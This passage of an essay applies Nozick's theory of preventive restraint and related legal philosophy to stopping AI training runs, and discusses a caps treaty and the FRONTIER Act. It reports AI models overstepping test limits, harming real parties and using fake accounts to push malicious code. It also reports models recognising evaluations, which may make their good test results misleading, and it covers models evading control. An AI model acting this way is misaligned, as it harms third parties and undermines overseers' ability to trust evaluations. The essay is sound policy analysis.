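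Predictions are even harder when the crime is rare. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 will commit a terrorist attack. A test that correctly classifies 90% of attackers and 90% of everyone else is probably better than any actual test for terrorism. But it would flag 99 of the 990 other people along with 9 of the attackers, so only about 8% of those flagged would be attackers.

Some of the people counted as false positives in these error rates may have committed crimes that nobody recorded, because the police don't catch every offender. A man who is detained also can't show that the prediction about him was wrong, whereas the public soon hears about a prisoner who kills someone after his release. Allen and Laudan stress that failing to detain dangerous people has innocent victims too. That is a serious harm, but Nozick's objection to detention doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions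 are.

For AI, a false positive is a training run that the government stops although it would have done no harm. In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, Beyleveld and Brownsword ask whether worries about false positives carry over from punishment to prevention, which may manage a risk without blaming anyone. They argue that the principles of just punishment should still guide restrictions aimed at individuals, including restrictions aimed at them as members of a class. A developer whose run is stopped by mistake loses money, but nobody goes to prison for something he would never have done. So it is reasonable to tolerate more mistakes about training runs than about people. Mistakes would still harm patients if they delayed a new medicine, and those patients would probably receive no compensation.

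### What experts believe about AI

Nobody can check predictions about AI disasters against thousands of earlier AI disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 risks. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. With practical safeguards, their average estimate was still above 10%.

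The researchers describe these figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The confidence interval for the 21.5% figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the experts' answers varied. It doesn't mean the true chance is probably in that range, because the experts might all be making the same mistake.

The estimate also can't show whether a government may stop a particular run, because it covers AI development worldwide. If there were 100 large runs before the end of 2030, and each independently added the same risk, a total chance of 21.5% would mean a chance of only about 0.24% per run. The experts' category combines accidents with deliberate misuse, which Nozick's test treats differently. Part of the 21.5% therefore depends on wrong decisions that people haven't yet made, and the study doesn't separate that part from the rest.

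### Testing a model directly

Testing gives better evidence about a particular system. Researchers can copy a model and put it in the same situation hundreds of times, starting afresh each time. They can remove its safeguards or change one detail to find out what affects its behaviour. Nobody can restart a man's life and offer him the same temptation again. Even if someone could, for Nozick the man's next decision would still be his to make, however perfect the record of his past behaviour. A trained model's parameters, by contrast, already largely determine how often it will act in a certain way in a given situation.

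AISI tests AI models' hacking skills on simulated company networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its fastest run cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

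No tool for predicting violence separates people nearly as clearly as this test separated the models. But 12 successes don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, and the runs were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

Like country Y's tanks, the Zero Energy result concerns strength, but the further-decision test requires evidence that the model may do harm nobody asked for.

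Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people or organizations. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. Even so, this rate is much closer to what Nozick's test needs than the fact that a model can break into a network.

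### Why test results may mislead

A test may make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Thesis9 notes that AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off and no security team defending the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The public version is harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test without safeguards may be a better guide to the danger during training, before the model has had all the safety training it needs for release.

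An all-or-nothing test can also hide gradual progress. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished an easier, 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If we simplify by treating the steps as independent and equally difficult, a model with an 80% chance of success at each step would finish all 32 less than once in 1,000 attempts. With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A moderate improvement in skill can therefore look like a sudden change from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

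This may be part of what happened with Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 separate hacking challenges, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. That is a large improvement, but Sol could already solve some of the challenges and Astra still failed most of them. Regulators who had watched only Zero Energy would have had little warning. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI itself had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

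Timing is a greater problem for anyone who wants to stop a training run before it starts, because the model does not yet exist. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that for several years regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used to train it. Those predictions work less well when progress comes from other methods. Testing only the finished model catches some dangers too late. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wants outside testers to have the same access as employees while the developer is still working on the model. At the start of a run, the authorities may have to rely on tests of earlier models, much as an assessor relies on a person's record.

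A model may also recognize that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But if it behaved better because of the test, its good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as a prisoner's politeness to the parole board is weak evidence of how he treats his family. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recreations of the July incident, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test.

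Believing that a situation is unreal can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This weakens a developer's possible defence that such a model would never attack anyone it believed to be real. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

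Developers can make tests harder for models to recognize by copying ordinary work. OpenAI built a simulation from more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It concluded from a wider set of tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. Testers can still miss things, and AISI treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds. So a bad result is usually more informative than a good one, since a model that attacks nobody may be safe or may have detected the test. If a model attacks real people in a fifth of its runs, the authorities have learned that it can go wrong in this way, whether or not it had detected a test.

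## What else could justify restraint before any harm has occurred?

Even if evidence shows that a model sometimes attacks people, we still need to know who may stop its developer, and why. The further-decision test answers this only for harms that would occur without another wrong decision. It doesn't cover much of what frightens people, such as a company that will probably give in to temptation later. Other philosophers and lawyers have tried to justify early restraint on different grounds, and some of their arguments apply to cases where Nozick's test would forbid it.

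### Innocent threats and quarantine

One of these grounds appears in Nozick's own book, long before he discusses preventive restraint (pp. 34–35). In his example, you are at the bottom of a deep well and somebody throws a man down it. You will break his fall, so he will survive, but he will crush you. You have a ray gun that could disintegrate him before he lands. Nozick calls the man an innocent threat because he endangers you without having chosen to. If he had jumped on purpose, he would be an aggressor. Nozick thinks a ban on aggression doesn't forbid force against an innocent threat, and that different principles must apply. Nozick doesn't say what those principles are, or whether the falling man could shoot back in self-defence.

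If you may kill an innocent man who is falling down a well toward you, it seems much easier to justify stopping a computation. A developer also has less to complain about than the falling man, because it chose to start its training run and hopes to profit from it. However, the man is certain to crush you, while most training runs hurt nobody. The example suggests that restraint doesn't require fault, but it doesn't show how likely the harm has to be.

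Nozick also mentions innocent shields, such as prisoners whom an aggressor has strapped to the front of his tanks. The prisoners threaten nobody, but defenders can't hit the tanks without hitting them. A government that cuts the power to a data centre to stop one dangerous model might also cut off a hospital that rents computers in the same building. Nozick asks whether one may knowingly injure shields and leaves the question open, so a right to stop the model wouldn't automatically include a right to harm the hospital's patients.

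Quarantine is the usual real example of restraint without fault. Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, regards it as uncontroversial that a state may confine innocent, responsible people with communicable diseases if nothing less intrusive will protect others. But he says free societies find it abhorrent to confine a responsible person who has done no wrong merely to prevent his future conduct. Quarantine differs, in his view, because it is directed at microorganisms and doesn't depend on anything the patient might do.

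Corrado makes the distinction more exact (pp. 812–813). Someone with a highly contagious disease may infect people just by being near them, however careful she is. If a disease spreads only through identifiable, voluntary acts, the patient can avoid doing harm by avoiding those acts. Corrado thinks that HIV may be a disease of this kind, and that confining a carrier would then be as hard to justify as preventive detention. He is in effect applying the further-decision test to medicine. He admits it is odd that the state may confine a considerate patient who can't help infecting people, but may not confine a malicious patient with a less contagious disease until he tries to spread it.

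The philosopher Thomas Douglas doubts that quarantine and detention are so different. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), he considers six arguments that detention is always worse in at least one respect, and rejects them all. Four concern effects that vary from case to case, such as stigma. Another is that detained people suffer more than they deserve, but Douglas replies that quarantined people don't deserve to suffer either.

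The sixth argument is that detention may be disrespectful. A man is dangerous because of how he may choose to act, so perhaps the state should reason with him rather than cage him like an animal. Douglas answers that the state can do both, for example by combining detention with therapy. Acting on a prediction that people will behave badly isn't always disrespectful either. If very rich people cheat more on their taxes, a government that closes the loopholes they use doesn't obviously insult them. Douglas leaves open whether detention is usually worse than quarantine, and he assumes for the sake of argument that offenders haven't forfeited any relevant rights.

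This is a good reply to people who object that detention is insulting, but Nozick's objection is that it takes away nearly everything the prisoner had a right to, even if the jailer treats him politely. The tax inspector's case is different because closing a loophole takes away nothing the rich man had a right to.

Quarantine is a useful model for a system that acts outside its bounds during training. The authorities could order the developer to disconnect the system from every network until somebody had explained what went wrong. The order would have to end when the danger did, and it would imply no blame.

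A cap on every training run above a certain size is harder to defend in this way, though actual quarantines raise the same difficulty. If the government confines a whole district where one person in 50 has a disease, the other 49 threaten nobody. They aren't innocent threats, so self-defence can't justify confining them. Supporters of such a quarantine have to appeal to the common good, and so do supporters of a cap that would stop many harmless runs.

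### A duty to stop oneself

A defender of detention might reply that everyone in a dangerous group is dangerous, including those who would never have harmed anyone. Corrado explains the argument with cars that have no brakes (p. 792). The police keep such cars off the road because of their present condition, without asking whether each one would have hit somebody. The argument is less convincing when applied to a sane man, since he can decide not to harm anyone, but much more convincing when applied to a training run that might get out of its developer's control.

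Michael Davis and Stephen Morse developed a more ingenious argument, which Corrado examines at length (pp. 805–811). The authorities show Jones, a dangerous man, their evidence about him and offer him a place in a special facility. If he refuses, he commits reckless endangerment, and they may imprison him for it. He is therefore confined either with his consent or as deserved punishment for a crime. Morse's version applies only to people with a history of serious violence, or of commitment for dangerous behaviour, who know they are at extremely high risk of soon causing serious harm. They would commit the crime by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

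Corrado replies that Jones can prevent the harm without locking himself up, by not attacking anyone. He also denies that the prospect of a future wrong creates a duty to do whatever would prevent it. Suppose a man has two equal debts due tomorrow but has wasted some of his money and can pay only one. If he had to do whatever would prevent each default, he would have to withhold the money from each creditor to pay the other, so he would be forbidden to pay either.

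A developer can't always answer as Jones does. If its system might break out while everyone at the company is behaving well, a resolution to behave well won't prevent the harm. The developer is more like Corrado's driver who has taken a sedative. Driving is enough by itself to put people in danger, so he has a duty not to start. Restraint would also burden the developer less than it would burden Jones. Corrado points out that confinement would stop Jones from walking down Main Street, visiting a friend or living with his family, all of which he has a right to do (p. 808). Someone who has to give up a dangerous instrument loses only the use of it.

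So the argument that fails against Jones would support a law against starting or continuing a training run while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk. That awareness could be hard to prove. Corrado notes that Jones might reasonably disbelieve the evidence against him because he knows his own determination not to hurt anyone (p. 809). A company's engineers might trust their precautions just as sincerely, though they would find it harder to claim such trust after an escape or after publishing a warning about the model. But a law that punished only conscious risk-taking would discourage companies from investigating, as would a law that covered only models known to be dangerous, so lawmakers would probably have to require testing as well.

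### Losing the presumption of obedience

Alec Walen would permit some preventive detention of people who are able to choose to obey the law. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), Walen argues that a criminal can forfeit the presumption that he will be law-abiding, just as he can forfeit his liberty. The state normally owes everyone this presumption out of respect for their ability to choose, but someone who has shown enough disrespect for the law no longer deserves it. This loss, which Walen means by lost status, applies only to people convicted of a very serious crime or a string of serious crimes, and it lasts for a limited time.

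Suppose a court sentences a man to ten years in prison and takes away the presumption for fifteen. After his ten years in prison, the state may detain him for up to five more if he is still dangerous. Losing the presumption is part of his punishment, so the loss has to be proportionate to his crime, and a court couldn't take the presumption away from a shoplifter.

Corrado had already criticized a similar idea (pp. 804–805), Jean Floud and Warren Young's claim that people have a right to be presumed harmless, which they lose only through culpable wrongdoing. Only evidence of guilt should defeat a presumption of innocence, but a presumption of harmlessness is about danger. Corrado sees no good reason why strong evidence of danger shouldn't defeat it, even if the person has never committed a crime. If he is right, the theory doesn't protect anyone experts can show to be dangerous.

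Walen has a fairly good answer, because his presumption isn't an estimate of how a person will behave. A mother who suspects that her daughter will hold a party might still give her a house key, because she thinks the girl is old enough to be trusted until she does something wrong. After the party, the mother can take back the key. It is less clear why a state should withdraw its trust from a man for fifteen years rather than for eleven years or for life.

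Lost status would justify strict supervision of an AI developer with a serious criminal record. A court could require a repeat offender to get approval for every large training run for five years, while its rivals needed none. Lost status would not justify restraining a company with a clean record, even if its next run was obviously dangerous. A company can also escape its record more easily than a person can, by moving its staff and computers to a new firm, so a court would have to apply the penalty to the new firm too.

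Kimberly Ferzan doesn't require an earlier conviction. She starts from self-defence. Even before he lands a blow, an attacker loses his right not to be stopped. Ferzan argues that people who culpably take steps towards harming someone make themselves liable to restraint in a similar way, even if they are far from completing the crime. Corrado also separates people who are currently trying to commit a crime from those who may decide to later. He calls stopping the first group "punitive restraint" and says he can't imagine a more basic right of the community (p. 790).

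This ground covers much the same cases as Nozick's exception for a planned prelude, but it also explains why the person can't complain. A man who buys rope to strangle his employer has brought the restraint on himself, and nobody owes him compensation for taking the rope from him.

But people often abandon their plans. The man may feel ashamed by the next morning, and locking him up for years for buying a rope seems excessive. Someone who accepts Ferzan's view can reply that a person may be liable to restraint without being liable to imprisonment. The police could take the rope, warn the employer and watch the man until they had good reason to think he had given up his plan.

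Ordinary AI training isn't a culpable step, because the developer doesn't intend harm and doesn't usually ignore an unjustified risk. Switching off monitoring to save money after an escape might well be one. Ferzan's argument would then allow others to halt the run until the company restored its monitoring, but not to close the company merely because they expected it to behave worse in future.

### The victims of leaving people free

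Allen and Laudan think this debate pays too little attention to those killed by dangerous people who are free. In American data for 1990 to 2002, people who were on bail or had fled while on it accounted for 13% of homicide arrests but only 0.12% of adults (pp. 796–797). They estimate that the country could save around 1,500 lives a year by denying bail to everyone who is accused of a violent crime or has a history of violence.

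Allen and Laudan acknowledge that the estimate assumes that most people arrested for homicide are guilty and that most of the killings wouldn't have happened if the killer had been in jail. The 13% figure comes from the 75 largest counties, which had about half of the country's reported violent crime, and it may not hold elsewhere.

We can also use their notes to estimate part of the harm of detention. About one in 152 people on bail for a violent crime was charged with a murder committed while on bail. A court that detained them all would hold about 151 others for each person who would have faced such a charge. If each spent six months in jail, those 151 people would lose about 75 years of freedom in total. That is a lot of lost freedom to weigh against one life, although detention would also prevent other crimes, and most people would rather spend six months in jail than die.

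Corrado gives an example with much better odds (p. 794). Suppose the authorities know that six people in a group of ten will commit murder, but not which six. Detaining all ten would imprison four people who would not have killed anyone, while releasing them all would lead to six deaths. Anyone who objects only to false positives has to weigh these losses and would probably accept detention. Nozick would still ask what entitles anyone to imprison the six before they have decided to kill.

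On Nozick's account, only the murderer violates the victim's rights, not the official who left him free. Allen and Laudan would find this distinction artificial, since nearly everything a government does, including where it builds hospitals and roads, affects who lives and who dies (p. 787). But a government can build a hospital without imprisoning anyone, so detention may still need a special justification.

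In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse calls openly consequentialist detention coherent but politically and practically unacceptable. He would confine people only on grounds of desert or disease, and admits that this limit makes the public less safe. In *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, Morse (2004) concluded that pure preventive detention violates basic American assumptions about liberty, and then set out the case for it.

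Allen and Laudan don't want the state to detain people whenever a calculation favours it. They call an unconstrained, risk-based criminal law "substantively abhorrent" (p. 802). They also think it abhorrent not to act once a risk reaches "a certain probability", but they don't say what that probability is.

Their examples of possession crimes are more useful for AI than their figures on bail. New York has at least 115 felony possession offences. American federal law makes it a crime to possess bombs or bomb-making equipment without a licence, even for someone who has threatened nobody and plotted with nobody (p. 791). A licence requirement for large training runs would follow the same pattern. Under the further-decision test, only the danger of accidents counts in favour of a law on explosives, as with guns. People who also support the law because a buyer might later choose to use the explosives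 have to reject the test, at least for very dangerous objects.

Nobody can yet repeat the bail calculation for AI, but one point about mistakes also applies there. When a court wrongly acquits a murderer, the victim is already dead, whereas failing to step in beforehand lets the death happen (pp. 801–802). This reason for acting early is even stronger when the harm might leave nobody to hold a trial.

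Corrado would let a government restrain innocent people for the common good only if the restraint was necessary to prevent serious harm and the government compensated them fully, as if it had taken their property for public use (pp. 813–814). If I break your gun to stop you shooting me, I owe you nothing, but if I borrow it to hammer in the nail that will save my dam, and it breaks, I owe you for the gun. Similarly, a government that stopped a reckless developer would owe the developer nothing, but if it stopped a careful developer because the whole industry was moving too fast, it would owe the company its entire loss, which might be billions of dollars. Nozick's principle would usually cost the public much less, because it requires payment only for disadvantages.

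### Overt acts and last chances

The ordinary law of self-defence is stricter about timing than any of these theories. It usually permits force only when a threatened harm is about to happen, a requirement lawyers call imminence. The force must also be necessary and proportionate to the danger.

Rothbard was stricter still. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (p. 78), he required a threat to be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and to show itself in an overt act. Otherwise, he thought, rulers could use vague future dangers to excuse any kind of tyranny. His rule has the advantage that witnesses can check whether somebody has raised a gun, whereas a government can always claim to fear what its critics might do next year. But it would forbid almost every pre-emptive limit on AI, because a company that starts a training run isn't attacking anyone.

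Requiring imminence can leave people helpless, however. Imagine that a ship's passenger discovers that another passenger has decided to kill him when they reach port in a week, where a gang of the man's armed friends is waiting. His only chance to lock the man in a cabin is tonight. Because the killing is a week away, under a strict rule he would have to wait until he could no longer save himself. Most people would let him lock the man up tonight. Imminence seems to matter mainly as a sign of necessity. When an attack is seconds away, there is usually no time to do anything else, but sometimes the alternatives run out much earlier.

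Some writers on preventive war therefore ask whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm, rather than how soon it will happen. In 2004, the legal philosopher David Luban argued that a general right of preventive war would make war far too common, since rival states could each regard the other's growing strength as a reason to strike. But he would allow preventive war against a narrow class of rogue states with violent ideologies, a record of aggression and a growing ability to carry out their threats.

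Luban's worry is serious for AI too. If a country thinks a training run will soon give its rival overwhelming power, it may see this month as its last chance to bomb the data centre. The rival might then attack first. The danger is much smaller inside a country, where a court can order a company to stop and the company has no army. Yet on Nozick's view a government has no rights that individuals didn't already have (p. 89), so a last-chance rule for officials seems to cover saboteurs too. He could reply that officials may still stop private people from using unreliable methods to decide when the last chance has come, as his dominant agency stops people who rely on tea leaves.

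A last-chance rule suits a danger that nobody can stop once it becomes visible. OpenAI could safely take hours to end the run in the September incident because the agent only sent questions to a chatbot. A system that could copy itself to computers around the world in ten minutes would have become impossible to stop well before those hours were up. If developers waited for such a system to commit an overt act, the act would succeed before they could intervene.

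The rule also requires the authorities to wait if a later chance to act would work just as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the authorities let it begin, monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting the danger, and an attempt to stop it then has an 80% chance of success. Waiting would therefore prevent 72% of the possible disasters and leave a risk of 0.28%, so forbidding the start would reduce the risk by only 0.28 percentage points more than waiting would. If attempts to stop the system after detection always failed, the start would be the last chance to prevent a disaster, and forbidding it would remove the full 1% risk.

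The figures will seldom be this clear, and people who already want to stop a run will be tempted to say that the last chance has come. A sensible version of the rule would require them to show why later measures were likely to fail. It would also require them to show how probable the harm was, because a last chance to prevent something very unlikely is a weak reason for force.

### Risk as theft

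In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, offered a libertarian argument for stopping developers that doesn't depend on whether they are attacking anyone. He argued that if a company takes a large risk with other people's lives, keeps the profits when things go well and can't pay when they go badly, it is taking something that belongs to those people. He called this a form of theft, which a free market has to prevent for the same reason it prevents burglary.

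Liability insurance normally covers damage that a company couldn't pay for by itself. If each of a hundred companies has a 1% chance of causing ten times more damage than it could pay for, they can pool their money and pay whoever gets hurt. But insurance against the end of the world is worthless because nobody would be left to collect, and an insurer could sell it very cheaply. Soares therefore proposed that developers pay everyone in advance for exposing them to the risk. For example, planes flying over a house expose the people inside to a tiny risk of a fatal crash, and most people would presumably accept a small sum for that.

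Soares's proposal is close to the third of Nozick's ways to treat a risky act, in which the agent compensates everyone it endangers, whether or not it hurts them (pp. 75–76). Under Nozick's principle of compensation, neighbours who forbid a run may have to pay the developer, whereas Soares would make the developer pay the neighbours if it goes ahead. The two rules are compatible because they apply to different decisions, but Soares plainly thinks that the developer has to buy permission.

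The price would rise quickly with the risk. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people would accept a small risk of death at a rate of $1 million per life. A developer whose run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would pay each person $1, or $8 billion in total. At a 1% chance, it would pay each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, which no company could afford. In practice, the scheme would permit only very safe runs.

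Someone would have to decide how large the risk was, which gives a libertarian a strong reason to resist. A developer would have to pay or stop because officials believed its work might do harm, even if it had harmed no one. Nearly any activity might harm somebody, so a government that hated a newspaper could charge it for the risk that its articles would start a riot, and a religious government could charge unbelievers for the risk of divine punishment. Rothbard was trying to prevent officials from having this kind of discretion.

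Soares could reply that courts already have to decide which dangers are real. If a judge orders a man to remove dynamite stacked against his neighbour's wall, few people would think that this leads to tyranny, even if the man denies the danger. Lawmakers could limit the scheme to physical harm, place the burden of proof on officials and let an independent body assess the risk. These rules would help prevent officials from making people pay for blasphemy, but they help less when competent experts disagree about whether a danger is 10% or one in a million. A charge based on the first figure would bankrupt every developer, while a rich developer could easily pay one based on the second.

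Some people wouldn't accept any payment for a substantial chance of death, so if everyone had to consent, a single refusal would stop the run. If not everyone had to consent, somebody would be setting a price on other people's lives without their permission. A libertarian might tell a man who dislikes planes overhead to move, but nobody can move away from a danger to the whole world.

A developer might also offer to pay from its future profits. It could promise humanity 91% of the wealth that its AI creates instead of 90%, and claim that the extra 1% was worth more than any insurance premium. The promise would cost it nothing now, so it would have no added reason to be careful. Soares recognized that the calculations would be difficult, and he wasn't proposing a finished law. He doubted that the world could run such a scheme, and supported a worldwide halt enforced by governments as a last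 resort.

### When rights might yield to catastrophe

Soares tried to account for the greatest dangers within a theory of rights. It may be simpler to say that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. Nozick left that possibility open in his footnote on "catastrophic moral horror" (p. 30), but he didn't say what structure the rights would then have.

Nozick's argument for side constraints doesn't clearly rule out such an exception. The separateness of persons supports strong rights, but not necessarily absolute ones. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds an unjustified shift between "to some extent" and "entirely" in his chapter on the subject. Someone who agrees that people aren't simply resources for others can still think it right to push a stranger out of the way to reach a switch that will save a city.

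If there is an exception for terrible enough harms, it would also cover dangers that depend on a developer later choosing to do wrong. The further-decision test ignores those dangers, but a disaster that kills a city's people is just as harmful if it began with a wrongful decision. In the earlier example of a run with a 1% chance of harm now and a 4% chance of wrongful release later, the exception would apply to the whole 5%. Compensation might still be due afterwards, since a right can be overridden and still exist.

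It is much harder to say how probable the catastrophe would have to be. One approach is to decide how many deaths would justify overriding a right if they were otherwise certain, and then divide that number by 8 billion. The result is the probability of killing everyone that gives the same expected number of deaths.

| Certain deaths that would justify overriding the right | Equivalent chance of everyone dying |
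|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 8 |

Taken literally, the first two rows would destroy the rights that the exception was supposed to leave mostly intact. Almost anyone with a vivid imagination can describe a one-in-8-million route to human extinction, and nobody could prove the figure wrong. Force might then be permitted against a biologist, a diplomat or even a political pamphleteer. But it would be absurd to require that a catastrophe be more likely than not, because the authorities would then have to tolerate a 49% chance that everyone would die.

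The rule can avoid both results if it depends on the evidence for a probability as well as its size. When nothing of the kind has ever happened, people usually can't tell a probability of one in 8,000 from one in 8 million. An estimate of 1% based on repeated tests, known failures and the developer's own warnings deserves more weight, even though it is also uncertain. A 1% chance that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who thinks rights can ever be overridden should probably allow it in that case, at least when the restraint is as mild as stopping one computation. Imprisoning the engineers would need a much stronger justification, because it would violate more important rights and might prevent no more harm.

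A restraint should also be judged by how much it would reduce the danger. If halting one company lowers the world's risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% because its rivals carry on, the benefit is only a tenth of a percentage point. If the work moves to a less careful company, the halt may even make catastrophe more likely.

Existing surveys can't provide this figure. The estimate by Saeri and colleagues covers AI development worldwide and counts $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which is hardly the moral horror Nozick had in mind. Someone who wants to invoke his exception against a particular run needs to estimate the risk that the run will cause deaths on a vast scale, and how many of those deaths stopping it would prevent.

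## Which limits on AI developers would pass these tests?

The limits now on offer range from a ban on nearly all large training runs to a duty to publish a safety plan.

### A worldwide cap on training

One of the harshest proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the banned level in about 28 hours. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent,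 outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the same speed, would take about two years to reach the banned level.

The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. No government has adopted it, and its proposers concede that the political will doesn't exist.

They mainly fear that an AI system will take power by itself. That would require no further wrong decision by its developer, so the further-decision test doesn't rule out their cap in principle. But the test applies to each run separately, and they admit that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about four and five times the banned amount, respectively. Neither has caused a catastrophe, so the chance that one more run of that size would cause one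 must be very small. Other parts of the treaty fit the test even less well. Sixteen chips in a garage are like the rifle in the cupboard, and a researcher who publishes a better algorithm is like the person who publishes the bank's alarm plans.

Supporters of the treaty can't appeal to imminence or forfeiture, because the disaster may be years away and most of the people the treaty restrains have done nothing wrong. They have to rely on the catastrophe exception. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, an estimate they say many experts accept, is intolerable. If the estimate is right, it means 800 million expected deaths, but as with the survey estimates, we can infer little from it about the risk from any single training run.

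The treaty might remove much more of the danger than milder limits would, because a cap that covered everyone would leave no rival free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If restraint has to be effective to be justified, a limit can therefore become easier to justify by restraining more people. The proposers also make a last-chance argument that a halt will become harder to verify as chips spread. They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

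### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is much milder. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so it is not yet law. In November, three other members of Congress announced an outline for another bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

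The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains them:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on each one it releases, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents such as a theft of the model or a loss of control.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an independent auditor every year.
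- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also let an evaluator licensed by the government assess it continually.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The Act would largely displace these state laws.

None of these duties stops a training run, but their purpose matters because Nozick counts even a weekly visit to an official as preventive restraint. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by providing weapons help that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading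 control.

A model that commits crimes unsupervised or evades control can do harm without a further wrong decision by its developer. Harm from a model's help with weapons usually depends on an outsider's decision, a case Nozick left open. The definition mostly leaves out the danger that a developer will choose to rob or coerce people with its model. It therefore comes quite close to Nozick's line, although nothing suggests that its drafters were thinking of him. According to LawAI, a research group on law and AI, Trahan, however, supported the bill's earlier draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Those abilities are a form of strength, like country Y's tanks.

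The Act's paperwork would trouble Nozick less than its requirement that licensed evaluators judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test while exposing strangers to a danger they never accepted, and the gains might go to other people. Industry groups object for other reasons. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade association NetChoice warned that the audits in the earlier draft could expose trade secrets, though the Act does let companies remove these from the published reports.

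The Act's strongest power is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", he may suspend its development, release or internal use. He can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without notice if there is no time to give it, for at most 45 days. A final order requires written reasons and lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer can then go to court. An order also binds the company's successors. The official summary mentions no payment to a developer that turns out to have been harmless.

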